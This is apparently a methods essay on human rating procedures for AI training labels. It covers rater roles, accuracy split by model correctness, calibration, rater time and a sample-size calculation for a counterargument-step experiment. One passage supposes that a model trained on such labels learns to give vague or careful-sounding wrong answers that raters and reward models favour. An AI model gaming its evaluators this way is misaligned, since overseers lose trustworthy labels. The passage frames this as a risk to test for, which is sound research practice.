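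Each role that raters can play suggests a different aim for the procedure. Raters who extend the developer's judgement should give the verdict the developer would give, and the developer can overrule them. Raters who provide evidence about a fact should use whichever steps make them more accurate. But if the developer wants to know what a community thinks now, a step that changes raters' minds alters the opinions it is trying to measure. Raters who act as representatives with authority to decide have a good reason to deliberate, as legislators do before a vote. But a developer who writes the arguments they read would be influencing a decision that is supposed to be independent.

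Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate questions and designing each for the role that suits it. For an answer about a medical diagnosis, doctors could check the facts using whatever aids help them. Patients could give their first reaction to the tone. A representative panel could discuss whether the model should answer such questions.

### What to measure before adopting a step

Average accuracy can hide a step's main effect, so a developer should measure raters' accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. The table shows a hypothetical step that makes raters more sceptical.

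| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy when the model is right | 85% | 80% |
| Raters' accuracy when the model is wrong | 35% | 50% |
| Average if the model is right 75% of the time | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Average if the model is right 90% of the time | 80% | 77% |

The step seems to have no effect on the weaker model. On the better model it seems harmful, although it still helps raters catch mistakes. Whether catching those mistakes is worth some extra false alarms depends on how much damage an undetected mistake would do.

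If the labels store probabilities, the developer also needs to check how well calibrated they are. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for both answers chose at least as accurately as others but gave worse probabilities. Weighting labels by those probabilities could cancel the benefit of reading both sides.

A step should also work for raters who weren't in the first trial, and keep working as raters gain practice. Coyne notes that agreement between raters is a reasonable check when all are trying to match the same standard. It makes less sense when the developer wants to record a range of opinions, because a step could raise agreement by suppressing real differences.

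Because some procedures take raters longer, the developer should compare procedures that use the same total rater time, including training, failed attempts and work that the developer has to replace. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study, participants took about half as long when they didn't have to learn a rule.

The hardest test of a rater procedure is whether it still improves labels after a model has been trained on them. Asking raters to write a counterargument may help with today's answers because models haven't yet been trained on labels made that way. A model trained on those labels might learn to write vague answers that are difficult to object to. To test this, the developer could train two copies of the same model, one on labels made with the counterargument step and one on labels made without it, and have experts with plenty of time check a sample of each copy's answers. A first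 check that needs less compute would be to train only a reward model on each set of labels, have one model write many answers to each question, and compare the answers each reward model scores highest. If the reward model trained with the counterargument step favours more answers that sound careful but are wrong, full training would probably make the problem worse.

### An experiment to measure a procedure effect

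Suppose researchers want to know whether raters judge answers to tax questions more accurately if they first write the best reason for the answer they don't favour. The researchers collect several hundred questions with known answers and have a model write a correct and an incorrect answer to each. They randomly assign raters either to choose immediately or to write the reason and then choose. Each rater should stay with one procedure, since someone who has been writing counterarguments may keep thinking of new ones after the instruction ends.

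Both groups judge the same questions for the same hourly pay and see the replies in random order. The researchers decide in advance how to measure accuracy and which raters to exclude. They should base exclusions on a comprehension test taken before the procedures differ, to avoid the problem in the van experiment. They should also report how many people in each group quit, because writing may make the least careful raters quit.

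The number of verdicts they need depends on the size of the effect they want to detect. If accuracy is p₁ without the step and p₂ with it, the number per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Each group needs about 1,470 independent verdicts to detect a rise from 60 to 65 per cent, and about 350 to detect a rise from 60 to 70 per cent.

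Verdicts from the same person aren't independent, because some raters are better than others. If each rater gives m verdicts, and two verdicts from the same rater have correlation ρ, the researchers need to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.05.

| Verdicts per rater | Verdicts per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 5 | 1,760 | 352 |
| 20 | 2,860 | 143 |
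| 50 | 5,060 | 101 |

Asking each rater for more verdicts reduces the number of raters needed, but with this correlation each group still needs more than 73, however many verdicts each rater gives. The experiment also needs many questions, since an effect found on four tax questions might not occur on others.

Testing the step on cases where the model is wrong takes even more data. If raters judge single answers from a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, only a quarter of their verdicts are about wrong answers. Detecting a rise of about five percentage points on those takes nearly 5,900 verdicts per group, even if all are independent. Researchers could show more wrong answers instead, but raters who notice may trust the model less than they would in ordinary work.

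The same arithmetic makes some of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results less certain. Each person in their training and rewording experiments compared 50 pairs of routes, and the statistical tests treated those choices as separate observations. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.05, the 22-point effect of training people to use the score so far would still be clear, but the 10-point effect of rewording the question could arise by chance nearly one time in ten. This rough calculation ignores how the researchers matched the pairs across groups.
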